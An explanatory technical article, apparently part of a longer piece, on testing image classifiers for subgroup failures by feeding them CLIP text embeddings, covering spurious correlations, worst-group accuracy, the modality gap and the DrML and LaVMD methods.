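# Using CLIP's text encoder to find bugs in image classifiers, and the limits of the method

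## Image classifiers that fail on subgroups

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Engineers usually judge it by its average accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. A classifier with a high average can still mislabel most pictures of one recognisable kind, such as waterbirds on land or men with blond hair. Since 2023 researchers have looked for such failures using sentences instead of pictures. They use CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021 that turns both pictures and sentences into vectors in the same space.

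### How a classifier picks up a shortcut

Most image classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor, which is a deep neural network, turns the pixels of a picture $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, the picture's features. A final linear layer then computes a score for every class $c$:

$$\text{score}_c(x) = w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$$

Training sets the weight vector $w_c$ and the constant $b_c$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The final layer never receives the picture itself. Text-based testing depends on the fact that this layer will produce a prediction from any vector of the right length.

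Training adjusts both parts to lower the average error on a set of labelled pictures. A feature can help lower that error whether it belongs to the object in the picture or to its surroundings. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) give the example of a classifier that has to tell chickens from airplanes. Most photographs of airplanes contain sky and most photographs of chickens contain ground, so a network can classify most of these photographs correctly by telling sky from ground, which is easier. It will tend to mistake a chicken in the air for an airplane.

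The link between airplanes and sky is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but does not define the class. Yenamandra and colleagues call an attribute spurious only if it is easier to learn than the class and the images that have it belong overwhelmingly to one class (typically at least 70% in their experiments). The images of one class that share an attribute form a subgroup. Airplanes in the sky are bias-aligned, since they follow the correlation, and airplanes on water are bias-conflicting, since they break it.

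Backgrounds are the standard example. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists others: image textures, clinical heuristics in medical data, and demographic attributes such as gender and race.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++

Three datasets appear often in this literature. Each has a spurious correlation that researchers already know about, so they can check whether a bug-finding method finds it.

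Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. Landbirds are also far more numerous, so the four subgroups differ greatly in size, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

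CelebA contains celebrity photographs annotated with 40 attributes. The usual task is to classify hair as blond or dark, where "dark" means "not blond", and the spurious attribute is gender. The dark-haired class is split almost evenly between women and men, but most people in the blond class are women. Blond men, the only bias-conflicting subgroup, appear in just 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures.

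NICO++ uses real photographs throughout. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, searched the web for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass", downloaded over a million pictures, and kept about 232,400 on which two annotators agreed. The full dataset has 80 categories. For bug-finding, Yenamandra and colleagues merged categories into six broad classes and gave each a dominant context:

- mammals with rock
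- birds with grass
- plants with dim lighting
- land vehicles with autumn scenes
- boats with water
- aircraft with an outdoor setting

In the strictest version, 95% of the training pictures in each context show the class paired with it. For example, 95% of the pictures with rocks show mammals. The other 5% of the 7,839 training pictures are spread over 30 bias-conflicting subgroups, or roughly 13 pictures each. Waterbirds has two such subgroups and CelebA has one, so NICO++ is by far the hardest of the three for a method that has to name every failure.

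### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, trained classifiers on these datasets to get test cases with known bugs. The table gives each subgroup's share of the pictures and the accuracy they reported for it in the first version of their paper.

| Dataset | Subgroup | Share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on land | 73% | 98.72% |
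| Waterbirds | landbirds on water | 4% | 71.03% |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1% | 36.09% |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on water | 22% | 93.98% |
| CelebA | dark-haired women | 44% | 97.48% |
| CelebA | dark-haired men | 41% | 99.78% |
| CelebA | blond women | 14% | 81.59% |
| CelebA | blond men | 1% | 30.22% |

Accuracies of 36% and 30% are below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two labels. The CelebA classifier still has an average accuracy of 95.53%. Only one picture in a hundred shows a blond man, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only another 0.3 points.

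The average accuracy on Waterbirds is lower, 80.48%, mostly because of how the test set is composed. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it so that half of the landbirds stand on water and half of the waterbirds on land. Weighting the four accuracies by the shares in the table instead gives the same classifier an average of about 96%. Sagawa and colleagues report their averages with this weighting, so their figures are not directly comparable to the 80.48%.

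Classifiers trained on Waterbirds are less accurate on both bias-conflicting subgroups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, but not equally so. The makeup of the training set may explain the difference. Of every 74 training pictures with a land background, 73 show landbirds, while of every 26 with a water background, 22 show waterbirds. Land therefore predicts the type of bird more reliably than water does, and the network sees fewer counterexamples to that pattern.

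The standard remedy for a misleading average is to report worst-group accuracy as well, the accuracy on the subgroup where the classifier does worst:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \; \text{accuracy}(D_g)$$

Here $D_g$ is the set of test images in subgroup $g$. The value in the table is 36.09% for Waterbirds and 30.22% for CelebA. In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues report 40.0% and 35.6% for their classifiers on these datasets. They also add NICO++, where the failure is less severe, with accuracy of 86.7% on bias-aligned images and 75.1% on bias-conflicting ones.

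Sagawa and colleagues had found the same pattern with ResNet-50, a standard image network. Its test accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On the training pictures, it was at least 99.9% accurate even for the worst group. It had in effect memorised the rare cases, so an engineer looking for training errors would have found almost none.

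Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy also don't always change together. When Sagawa and colleagues put a much stronger penalty on large weights, average accuracy on CelebA rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.8%. When they stopped training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Choosing the model with the highest average can therefore mean choosing the one that is least accurate on the rare subgroup.

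*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) defines worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy across *pre-defined* subgroups, so the measure depends on someone having thought of the right ones. Even the right subgroups may be too coarse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes an experiment that changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds without directly changing the backgrounds. The worst-group accuracy of most training methods dropped notably.

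A lopsided dataset also isn't enough to show that a classifier has a bug. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that three pretrained vision models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the Waterbirds correlation, but does not explain why. CelebA remains a more useful test. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) still uses its hair-colour task, on models from the same family as CLIP, and finds that the worst group is typically blond men.

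### The error gap

To find a bug one needs a number for what a single attribute does to a single class. Jiang and colleagues use the error gap. For a classifier $h$, a class $y$ and an attribute $a$, it is

$$\Delta(y,a) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y,a)}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y)}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The first term is the error rate on images of the class that have the attribute and the second is the error rate on the class as a whole. If the difference exceeds some threshold $\epsilon$, the subgroup counts as a failure.

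*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser definition, in which an error slice is any subset of the test images with an error rate far above that of the whole test set. Blond women would be an error slice under this definition, because the CelebA classifier gets 18.4% of them wrong, about four times its overall error rate. But the blond class as a whole has an error rate of about 22% (using the shares in the table), so the error gap for "woman" is slightly negative, while for "man" it is about 48 points. The classifier has trouble with blond hair in general, and comparing within the class shows that being a woman does not add to it.

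The size of the gap still depends on the subgroup's share of its class. The classifier misclassifies 63.9% of waterbirds on land. In the balanced test set, where they are half of all waterbirds, the error rate for the class is 35.0% and the gap is 29 points. With the training set's proportions, the same classifier would have a class error rate of 8.9% and a gap of 55 points. The error gap is therefore better for ranking attributes within a class than for comparing datasets.

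Measuring a subgroup's error rate with images requires pictures labeled for both the attribute and the class, with enough of them in the rare subgroup to give a reliable estimate. Sagawa and colleagues rebalanced the Waterbirds test set because the rare subgroups would otherwise have been too small to measure reliably. They could do this only because they were making the pictures themselves. For CelebA, they had to use the existing photos of blond men.

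### How CLIP connects pictures and sentences

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each network projects its output to a vector of the same length, so a photograph and a sentence both become points in a shared embedding space. They trained the networks on 400 million pictures from the internet and the texts that accompanied them.

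The two encoders learn by matching. CLIP takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity of every picture to every text, $N \times N$ similarities in all. The measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones, and this contrast gives the procedure its name, contrastive training. More exactly, the loss treats each picture as a multiple-choice question with the $N$ texts as possible answers, does the same for each text with the $N$ pictures, and averages the two errors. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes over a billion comparisons in a single step. They had first tried to have a network predict the words of each caption, and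 the matching task turned out to be several times more efficient.

A model with this training can classify pictures for which it has had no labelled examples, which Radford and colleagues call zero-shot classification. One writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and encodes it as a vector $t_c$. One encodes the picture as $v$. The probability of class $c$ is then

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(v,t_c)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big(\cos(v,t_k)/\tau\big)}$$

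with a constant $\tau$ that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. On ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand categories, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% in this way. That equals the original ResNet-50, which had 1.28 million labelled pictures to learn from.

The wording of the sentence affects the result. The word "boxer" alone might mean a dog or an athlete, and internet captions are rarely a single word. Putting the class name into "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the vectors of 80 such templates raised it by another 3.5.

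Radford and colleagues point out that the text encoder here produces the weights of a linear classifier, so the sentence's vector acts as $w_c$ in the scoring formula for an ordinary classifier. In text-based testing, the weights instead come from training on pictures, and the sentence's vector replaces the picture's vector.

### Testing with sentences

The subgroups on which a classifier fails tend to be rare, so both the training set and the test set contain few pictures of them. Methods that cluster misclassified images need those pictures, but sentences are easy to write. Anyone can write "a photo of a waterbird in a forest", encode it with CLIP, pass the vector to the classifier and check whether it predicts "waterbird". Zhang and colleagues introduced this kind of test as DrML in February 2023. They showed that it can work even though a roughly constant offset, called the modality gap,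 separates CLIP's image vectors from its text vectors. However, DrML only handles classifiers that take CLIP's vectors as input, and most classifiers in use have their own feature extractors. In December 2023, Jiang and colleagues introduced LaVMD, which extends the test to these classifiers by training a small network, the adapter, to turn CLIP's vectors into the features of the classifier under test. LaVMD also uses a language model to propose the attributes to test, whereas DrML needs a person to list them.

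## Why a sentence can stand in for an image in CLIP

A text-based test gives a classifier a sentence's vector, although the classifier was trained only on image vectors. It is surprising that a sentence can stand in for an image this way, because CLIP usually places a photograph and its caption far apart. Zhang and colleagues found an average distance of 1.18 between photographs and their captions on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs captioned by people. CLIP's vectors all have length 1, so two at right angles are 1.41 apart, and a distance of 1.18 corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.30.

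The test can still work because much of this distance is an offset that nearly all pairs share. An offset that is the same for every image doesn't help distinguish classes, so under the right conditions a classifier learns to ignore it.

### The modality gap

Let $x$ be the vector of an image and $y$ the vector of its caption. The modality gap of the pair is the difference

$$g = x - y$$

The gap of a class $c$ is the same difference between averages, $g_c = \mathbb{E}[x \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid c]$. A classifier $h$ shows cross-modal transfer if it gives similar predictions for images and their captions:

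$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[D(h(x),h(y))\big] \approx 0$$

Here $D$ measures how much two predictions differ. In the simplest case, $D$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

The gap would do little harm if it were the same vector for every pair. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring the length of each gap and its cosine with the average gap. For CLIP on MS-COCO they found these means and standard deviations:

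| | Single pairs | Class averages |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gap | 1.18 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.04 |
| Cosine with the average gap | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |

The squared cosine is the share of a gap's squared length that lies along the average direction. This share is about 88% for class averages but only 49% for single image-caption pairs. So roughly half of the gap between a photograph and its caption is specific to that pair, and most of that half cancels out when averaged over a class. This is a reason to test a classifier with many sentences about a subgroup rather than just one.

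### Why a linear classifier can ignore the gap

Zhang and colleagues prove that transfer is exact under idealised conditions. Their Proposition A.1 assumes:

- **Constant gap:** $x - y = g$ for every image and its caption.
- **Orthogonality:** $g \cdot x$ is the same number for every image, so images do not vary along the gap.
- **Zero mean:** in the directions perpendicular to $g$, the image vectors average to zero.

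The classifier is linear and computes the scores $Wx$, where each row of the matrix $W$ holds the weights of one class. Training minimises a squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx - \tilde{e}_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

The target $\tilde{e}_c$ is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, minus the average of all such vectors, so the targets average to zero.

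For the proof, split each image vector into a part $\Pi(x)$ perpendicular to the gap and a part along it, $x = \Pi(x) + kg$. Orthogonality makes $k$ the same for all images. The error on one image is then $(W\Pi(x) - \tilde{e}_c) + kWg$. When one squares this and takes the average, the cross term disappears, because both $\Pi(x)$ and $\tilde{e}_c$ average to zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx - \tilde{e}_c \rVert^2 = k^2 \lVert Wg \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert W\Pi(x) - \tilde{e}_c \rVert^2$$

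The term $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W\Pi(x) - \tilde{e}_c \rVert^2$ depends only on how $W$ acts in directions perpendicular to $g$. Setting $Wg = 0$ leaves this term unchanged, removes $k^2 \lVert Wg \rVert^2$ and lowers the penalty, so the best weights satisfy $Wg = 0$. Since $Wx - Wy = W(x-y) = Wg = 0$, the image and the caption get the same scores.

A three-dimensional example shows what goes wrong when $Wg$ is not zero. Let the gap be $g = (0, 0, 1)$ and let an image have the vector $x = (0.6, 0.1, 0.5)$. (These vectors don't have length 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple.) The caption's vector is $y = x - g = (0.6, 0.1, -0.5)$. A classifier with the weights $(2, -1, 0)$ for "waterbird" gives both the score

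$$2 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.1 = 1.1$$

With the weights $(2, -1, 0.8)$, the image scores $1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5$ and the caption scores $1.1 - 0.4 = 0.7$. If the classifier predicts "waterbird" for any score above 1, it now labels the image a waterbird and the caption a landbird.

Every image in the example has 0.5 as its third coordinate, so the weight of 0.8 adds the same 0.4 to every image's score and can't help separate waterbirds from landbirds. A test on images would not reveal this problem. It shows up only with a caption, which has −0.5 in that position, so the weight subtracts 0.4 from its score.

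### Mean centring

One can also remove the gap before training. Mean centring subtracts the average image vector from every image vector, and the average text vector from every text vector:

$$x' = x - \mathbb{E}[x], \qquad y' = y - \mathbb{E}[y]$$

Zhang and colleagues train the classifier on the centred image vector $x'$ and test it on the centred caption vector $y'$. If the gap is constant, then $\mathbb{E}[x] - \mathbb{E}[y] = g$ and the two centred vectors are identical. If the average image in the example is $(0, 0, 0.5)$ and the average caption is $(0, 0, -0.5)$, both vectors become $(0.6, 0.1, 0)$, and even the weights $(2, -1, 0.8)$ give both a score of 1.1.

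Centring assumes only a constant gap, not orthogonality or a zero mean, and it works for any classifier, including nonlinear ones. However, the average text vector must be computed from a sensible set of sentences. If every sentence mentions water, the average will contain whatever CLIP encodes for "water", and subtracting it will remove part of the attribute the engineer wants to test.

### Transfer on MS-COCO

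To test transfer on real data, Zhang and colleagues trained two classifiers on CLIP's image vectors to predict which of 80 kinds of object a photograph contains, then gave them caption vectors instead. One classifier was a linear layer and the other a small neural network with one hidden layer. They used about 118,000 pairs of images and captions for training and 5,000 for evaluation, and left CLIP unchanged.

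The table gives their results as macro F1. An object's F1 score combines precision (the share of predicted instances that are real) with recall (the share of real instances that the classifier finds), and macro F1 averages this score over the 80 objects. Consistency is how often the predictions for the image and the caption agree.

| Classifier | Mean centring | Macro F1, images | Macro F1, captions | Consistency |
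|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | no | 4.4% | 4.4% | 86.4% |
| Linear | no | 67.9% | 54.3% | 96.4% |
| Linear | yes | 67.8% | 61.7% | 98.4% |
| Small network | no | 71.6% | 61.4% | 97.9% |
| Small network | yes | 71.3% | 63.6% | 98.1% |

The linear classifier loses 13.6 points when captions replace images. Centring recovers 7.4 of them and barely lowers its score on images. The small network loses less without centring and gains only 2.2 points from it.

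A consistency of 96.4% is further from perfect than it sounds, because the baseline is high. A classifier with random weights gives the same answer for a photograph and its caption 86.4% of the time, and one that answered "no" to every object would reach 100%. The linear classifier closes about 73% of the gap between the random baseline and full agreement without centring, and 88% with it. Its answers for the photograph and the caption differ on about three of the 80 objects without centring, and on slightly more than one with it. Three disagreements are a lot, because most photographs contain only a few of the 80 objects.

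Transfer also works in the other direction, though less reliably. A linear classifier trained on captions had a macro F1 of 66.3% on captions and 48.3% on images, and centring lowered the image score slightly, to 47.7%. Later researchers have still built on the effect. For example, *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) describes a classifier trained first on image vectors and then on vectors of written descriptions.

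### Why accuracy on text does not estimate accuracy on images

On ImageNet, by contrast, a classifier trained on images scored higher on text. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 40,000 of the validation images and tested it on the other 10,000, where it was right 70.9% of the time. They then made sentences by putting the 1,000 class names into 80 templates such as "a photo of a {label}". The same classifier was right on 85.2% of these sentences. With centring, it scored 70.5% on images and 87.5% on sentences.

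The likely explanation is that each of these sentences names the object and says little else, while a photograph may show it from an odd angle, half hidden or next to something more prominent. MS-COCO captions leave out some of the correct labels. For example, someone describing a photo of a family at dinner may not mention the chairs, even though "chair" is a correct label. Accuracy on text therefore depends partly on how explicitly the text gives the label, which is unrelated to how well the classifier recognises images.

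An engineer who tested the ImageNet classifier only on these sentences would measure an error rate of 15%, about half the true rate of 29%. The gap was larger in the reverse experiment, where a linear classifier trained on the sentences was 99.7% accurate on new sentences of the same kind but 49.5% accurate on images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the sentences' lack of variety.

Comparing a classifier's scores on two sentences is safer than relying on the score for one. "A photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a waterbird in a forest" name the class equally clearly, so if the classifier does worse on the second, the forest is a plausible cause. Text-based bug discovery relies on such differences, and DrML's results on known failing subgroups suggest that they can be informative.

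### Which assumptions fail in practice

If the proposition's assumptions held exactly, the classifier would score the same on captions as on images. The assumption that the gap is constant is the most clearly false, as the cosine of 0.70 for single pairs suggests. If it were true, centring would eliminate the whole loss on MS-COCO, but the linear classifier still loses about six points, which must come from differences between individual images and their captions. The gap also varies more between classes on ImageNet, where the average cosine for class gaps is 0.83 instead of 0.94.

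Orthogonality holds only approximately. Zhang and colleagues took each image vector's deviation from the average image and computed its cosine with the average gap, finding a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The mean would be close to zero anyway, because deviations from an average cancel out. CLIP's space has 512 dimensions here, so a direction chosen at random would typically give a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$. Images therefore vary little along the gap, but no less than they do along a typical direction. A classifier could still use some of that variation, particularly if the penalty on its weights is weak.

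In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of cosine for several models and datasets and found values close to zero. They note that the gap is not completely orthogonal in practice, and they remove the non-orthogonal part before shifting any vectors.

The zero-mean assumption fits DrML's measurements less well than it appears to. Zhang and colleagues remove the part of the average image vector that lies along the gap and report that the coordinates of what remains are 0.00 ± 0.02. But a vector with 512 coordinates of typical size 0.02 has a length of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{512} \approx 0.45$, almost half the length of an image vector. In the proof, a nonzero average can lead the classifier to put weight on the gap, because that direction can act as a constant that offsets the average. The effect is probably limited, since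 an ordinary final layer has its own constant $b_c$ that can do this. If training penalises the weights but not $b_c$, the best solution still has $Wg = 0$.

The proposition also covers only linear classifiers trained with squared error, whereas most image classifiers are trained with a different loss. The small network's results on MS-COCO suggest that transfer does not depend on these details. Zhang and colleagues give a separate argument that does not assume a constant gap. They analyse a simplified contrastive loss with vectors of unlimited dimension, and assume that the labels of the images paired with a text determine the text's label. Under these assumptions, a classifier whose weights for each class are the sum of that class's image vectors labels texts correctly, even if the loss leaves image and text vectors in different places.

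*Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model of training, the best text vector for a concept points towards the average image of that concept after subtracting a common centre. This supports mean centring and using a sentence to represent a subgroup. It gives less reason to expect a sentence to match any particular photograph.

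### Why training leaves a gap

Liang and colleagues, who described the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings in 2022, traced it to the state of the two encoders before training. An encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders produce two separate cones. Training raises the similarity of matching pairs but does not bring the cones together.

Chowers and colleagues explain why training might not close the gap between image and caption embeddings. The contrastive loss comes close to zero as soon as every image is nearer to its own caption than to any other caption, and this can happen while the two clusters are still far apart. They show that if training starts from two tight, well-separated clusters, it first reduces the variation within each cluster along the line that joins them. Once that variation is gone, and if images and captions match one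 to one, training aligns the pairs in all other directions without changing the separation. This leaves a constant gap perpendicular to both clusters, as Proposition A.1 assumes. Their theorems therefore give a reason to expect DrML's first two conditions to hold roughly in other contrastive models too.

Chowers and colleagues also dispute two other explanations of the gap. The first, an account from 2024, is that captions contain less information than images. Eslami and de Melo (2024), in *Mitigate the Gap*, describe this as the driving factor. Chowers and colleagues examine two images with one shared caption and find that the loss is lowest when all three points coincide. This shows that missing information need not create a gap, but a case with three points can't show what happens with millions of captions. The second explanation is that the vectors vary in too few directions. The simulations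 are more convincing evidence against this one, because a gap remained when the vectors initially varied equally in all directions and disappeared in a run where they initially varied in only one.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, removed the initial separation. They trained two copies of a small network, with identical starting weights, on differently distorted views of the same handwritten digits. A gap still appeared when the temperature, the constant $\tau$ in CLIP's formula, was low. At a temperature of 0.01, the average outputs of the two copies were 0.75 apart after training, and a linear classifier identified without error which copy had produced a vector. At a temperature of about 0.09, the distance was 0.07 and the classifier's accuracy was close to chance. CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07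 and falls to 0.01 during training.

In their explanation, the gap arises because a model can't match every pair correctly. At a low temperature $\tau$, the loss for a wrong match is roughly the margin by which the wrong caption wins, divided by $\tau$, so even a small margin produces a large loss. The model can reduce this loss without correcting the match by making all similarities more alike, which it does by squeezing the captions into a tight cluster at some distance from the image. Separate starting positions may contribute to CLIP's gap, but this experiment shows that a gap can form without them.

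### Whether removing the gap helps

Studies of this question disagree, partly because they remove the gap in different ways. Mager and colleagues compared several methods on one model, a version of CLIP they trained further on MS-COCO. In standard training, the false matches for an image are all captions. Their own method replaces some of those captions with other images, so the loss rises if images and captions move apart. The table shows the distance between the average image and average caption, and the zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

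| Training method | Distance | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 51.9% |
| Standard loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 15.5% |
| Extra terms that pull pairs together and spread vectors out | 0.12 | 43.6% |
| Mixed false matches, 1% mixing | 0.12 | 54.0% |
| Mixed false matches, 50% mixing | 0.05 | 46.3% |

Two models with the same gap of 0.12 differ by more than ten points in accuracy, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of how good a model is. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports similar evidence across models of different sizes. The gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but zero-shot performance did not improve steadily.

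Eslami and de Melo reduced the gap by having the image and text encoders share most of their weights and by adding a loss that spreads the image embeddings out. They trained their models from scratch on 12 million image-caption pairs. The average cosine similarity between matching pairs on MS-COCO rose from 0.47 to 0.67, and zero-shot accuracy rose from 31.4% to 32.8% on ImageNet and from 61.5% to 69.3% on the ten-class CIFAR-10 benchmark. Sharing weights without the extra loss also narrowed the gap, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 56.9%.

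Shifting the vectors of a trained model also has mixed effects. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) moved CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other along the average gap $g$. Zero-shot accuracy on ten datasets improved at first and then declined. In zero-shot classification, the text vector $t_c$ serves as the weights of class $c$, so the shift changes each class's score by an amount that depends on $g \cdot t_c$. If the gap were orthogonal to the differences between the class text vectors, this amount would be the same for every class and the ranking would not change. The amount varied between classes, and the classes it favoured tended to gain predictions (average rank correlation 0.80). Many of these new predictions were wrong.

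Chowers and colleagues avoid this problem by shifting the text vectors only along the part of the gap that is orthogonal to those vectors. This leaves accuracy unchanged, as their theory predicts, and makes the classifications less sensitive to noise in the vectors. The shift also improves accuracy on reworded answers to questions about images, although rewording doesn't satisfy the theory's assumptions. This matters for text-based testing because they report that changing the caption template can reduce such models' accuracy by more than 6%.

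Other papers advise against narrowing the gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies CLIP models that learn new tasks one after another, and argues for keeping the gap stable because forcing images and texts together disrupts what the models learned earlier. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) finds no consistent benefit in earlier attempts to narrow the gap, and considers it reasonable for images and texts to occupy separate regions.

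Most of this evidence comes from tasks that compare images with texts. In these tasks, a constant offset changes all the similarities by about the same amount, so it has little effect on which text scores highest. Text-based testing gives the classifier a text in place of an image, so the offset can change the prediction. DrML also trains its classifier on centred vectors, whereas Sato and colleagues shift the weights and inputs of an existing classifier. The results from Sato and colleagues are therefore not a strong argument against mean centring in DrML. Whether mean centring helps when CLIP has to imitate another classifier is a separate question.

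A closer parallel is a search engine that ranks images and texts in a single list, where the gap can favour one kind of result over the other. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) subtracts each modality's average vector, as in mean centring, and reports significantly better search results. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) links the gap to how well the vectors group items by meaning.

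Even where centring helps, it corrects only the averages. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that centring reduced the distance between CLIP's average image and text embeddings from 0.859 to 0.339, but barely changed a measure of the mismatch between the two full distributions (0.684 before, 0.686 after). For SigLIP, a similar model, that measure fell from 0.931 to 0.655, which is still a large mismatch.

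## Training CLIP to imitate another classifier

LaVMD's adapter connects CLIP to classifiers that compute their own features, such as ResNet-18, the small image network that Jiang and colleagues test. The final layer of the target classifier (the classifier under test) has weights only for its own features, so the adapter must reproduce those features from CLIP's vector for the same image. The adapter trains on images alone, and LaVMD uses sentences only after training.

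### Fitting the adapter

Write the target classifier as $h = \phi \circ f$, where $f$ is its feature extractor and $\phi$ its final linear layer. The symbol $\circ$ joins two functions, and the one on the right acts first. Let $E_I$ and $E_T$ be CLIP's image and text encoders, and $A$ the adapter. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect unlabelled images from the classifier's task.
2. Run each image $x$ through the target's feature extractor to get $f(x)$, and through CLIP's image encoder to get $E_I(x)$.
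3. Normalise CLIP's vectors to reduce the modality gap.
4. Train the adapter to bring $A(E_I(x))$ close to $f(x)$, leaving CLIP and the target unchanged.
5. Put the target's final layer on top of the adapter. This gives the image proxy, which classifies images by way of CLIP.
6. Swap CLIP's image encoder for its text encoder. This gives the text proxy, which classifies sentences.

Leaving out the normalisation, the two proxies are

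$$M_I = \phi \circ A \circ E_I, \qquad M_T = \phi \circ A \circ E_T$$

They differ only in the encoder. The loss for step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \big|\, f(x) - A(E_I(x)) \,\big|$$

Jiang and colleagues print this equation with plain bars, which could mean either the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, or the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. If the target's features are $(1, 2)$ and the adapter's output is $(1.3, 2.4)$, the L1 distance is 0.7 and the L2 distance is 0.5. In the first version of the paper, they compare several losses and mark L2 as their own, so the bars presumably stand for L2, possibly squared.

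The adapter is meant to copy the target's mistakes as well as its successes, so the loss contains no labels. If the target turns a picture of a waterbird in a forest into features that its final layer scores as "landbird", the adapter should learn to produce the same features.

Knowledge distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model. Usually the student copies the teacher's output probabilities. For a classifier with two classes, those probabilities depend on a single number, the difference between the two scores. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so copying features gives the adapter much more to learn from in each image.

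The adapter has one or two hidden layers of 1,024 units and a residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output so that the layer only learns a correction. Jiang and colleagues train it for up to 30 epochs (passes through the data). Some related methods instead map the classifier's features into CLIP's space. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, does this with a linear map.

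### What the method needs

Jiang and colleagues present LaVMD as a "sample-free" way to test any vision model, including one from a third party. The claims that it is sample-free and that it works on any model both need qualifying.

To use LaVMD, the engineer must have the weights of the target's final layer and be able to read the target's features for any image. A third party that hands over the whole model provides both. LaVMD as described would not work on a classifier that a company offers only as an online service returning a label for each uploaded picture, because the engineer would have neither the features nor the weights. The engineer could still train some other student on the returned labels.

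"Sample-free" refers to the testing stage, which needs no labelled or misclassified images. Fitting the adapter requires images, and Jiang and colleagues used the target classifiers' own training sets. An outside tester often won't have that set. Other images from the task could replace it, since the adapter needs no labels, but they have to resemble the images the classifier is used on. Fitting the adapter only to studio portraits gives it no data on how the target responds to outdoor ones.

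### How closely the proxies match

A text-based test is informative only if the proxy fails where the target fails. In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues measure this by comparing accuracies subgroup by subgroup and averaging the differences:

$$\text{mean difference} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \big|\, \text{accuracy}_g(\text{proxy}) - \text{accuracy}_g(\text{target}) \,\big|$$

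Here $G$ is the set of subgroups, and each counts equally however few images it has. The results, in percentage points, are:

| Proxy | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image proxy | 5.4 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Text proxy, depending on configuration | 5.2 to 11.3 | 3.6 to 21.7 | 17.6 to 27.3 |
| Linear adapter | 40.3 | 29.3 | 64.8 |

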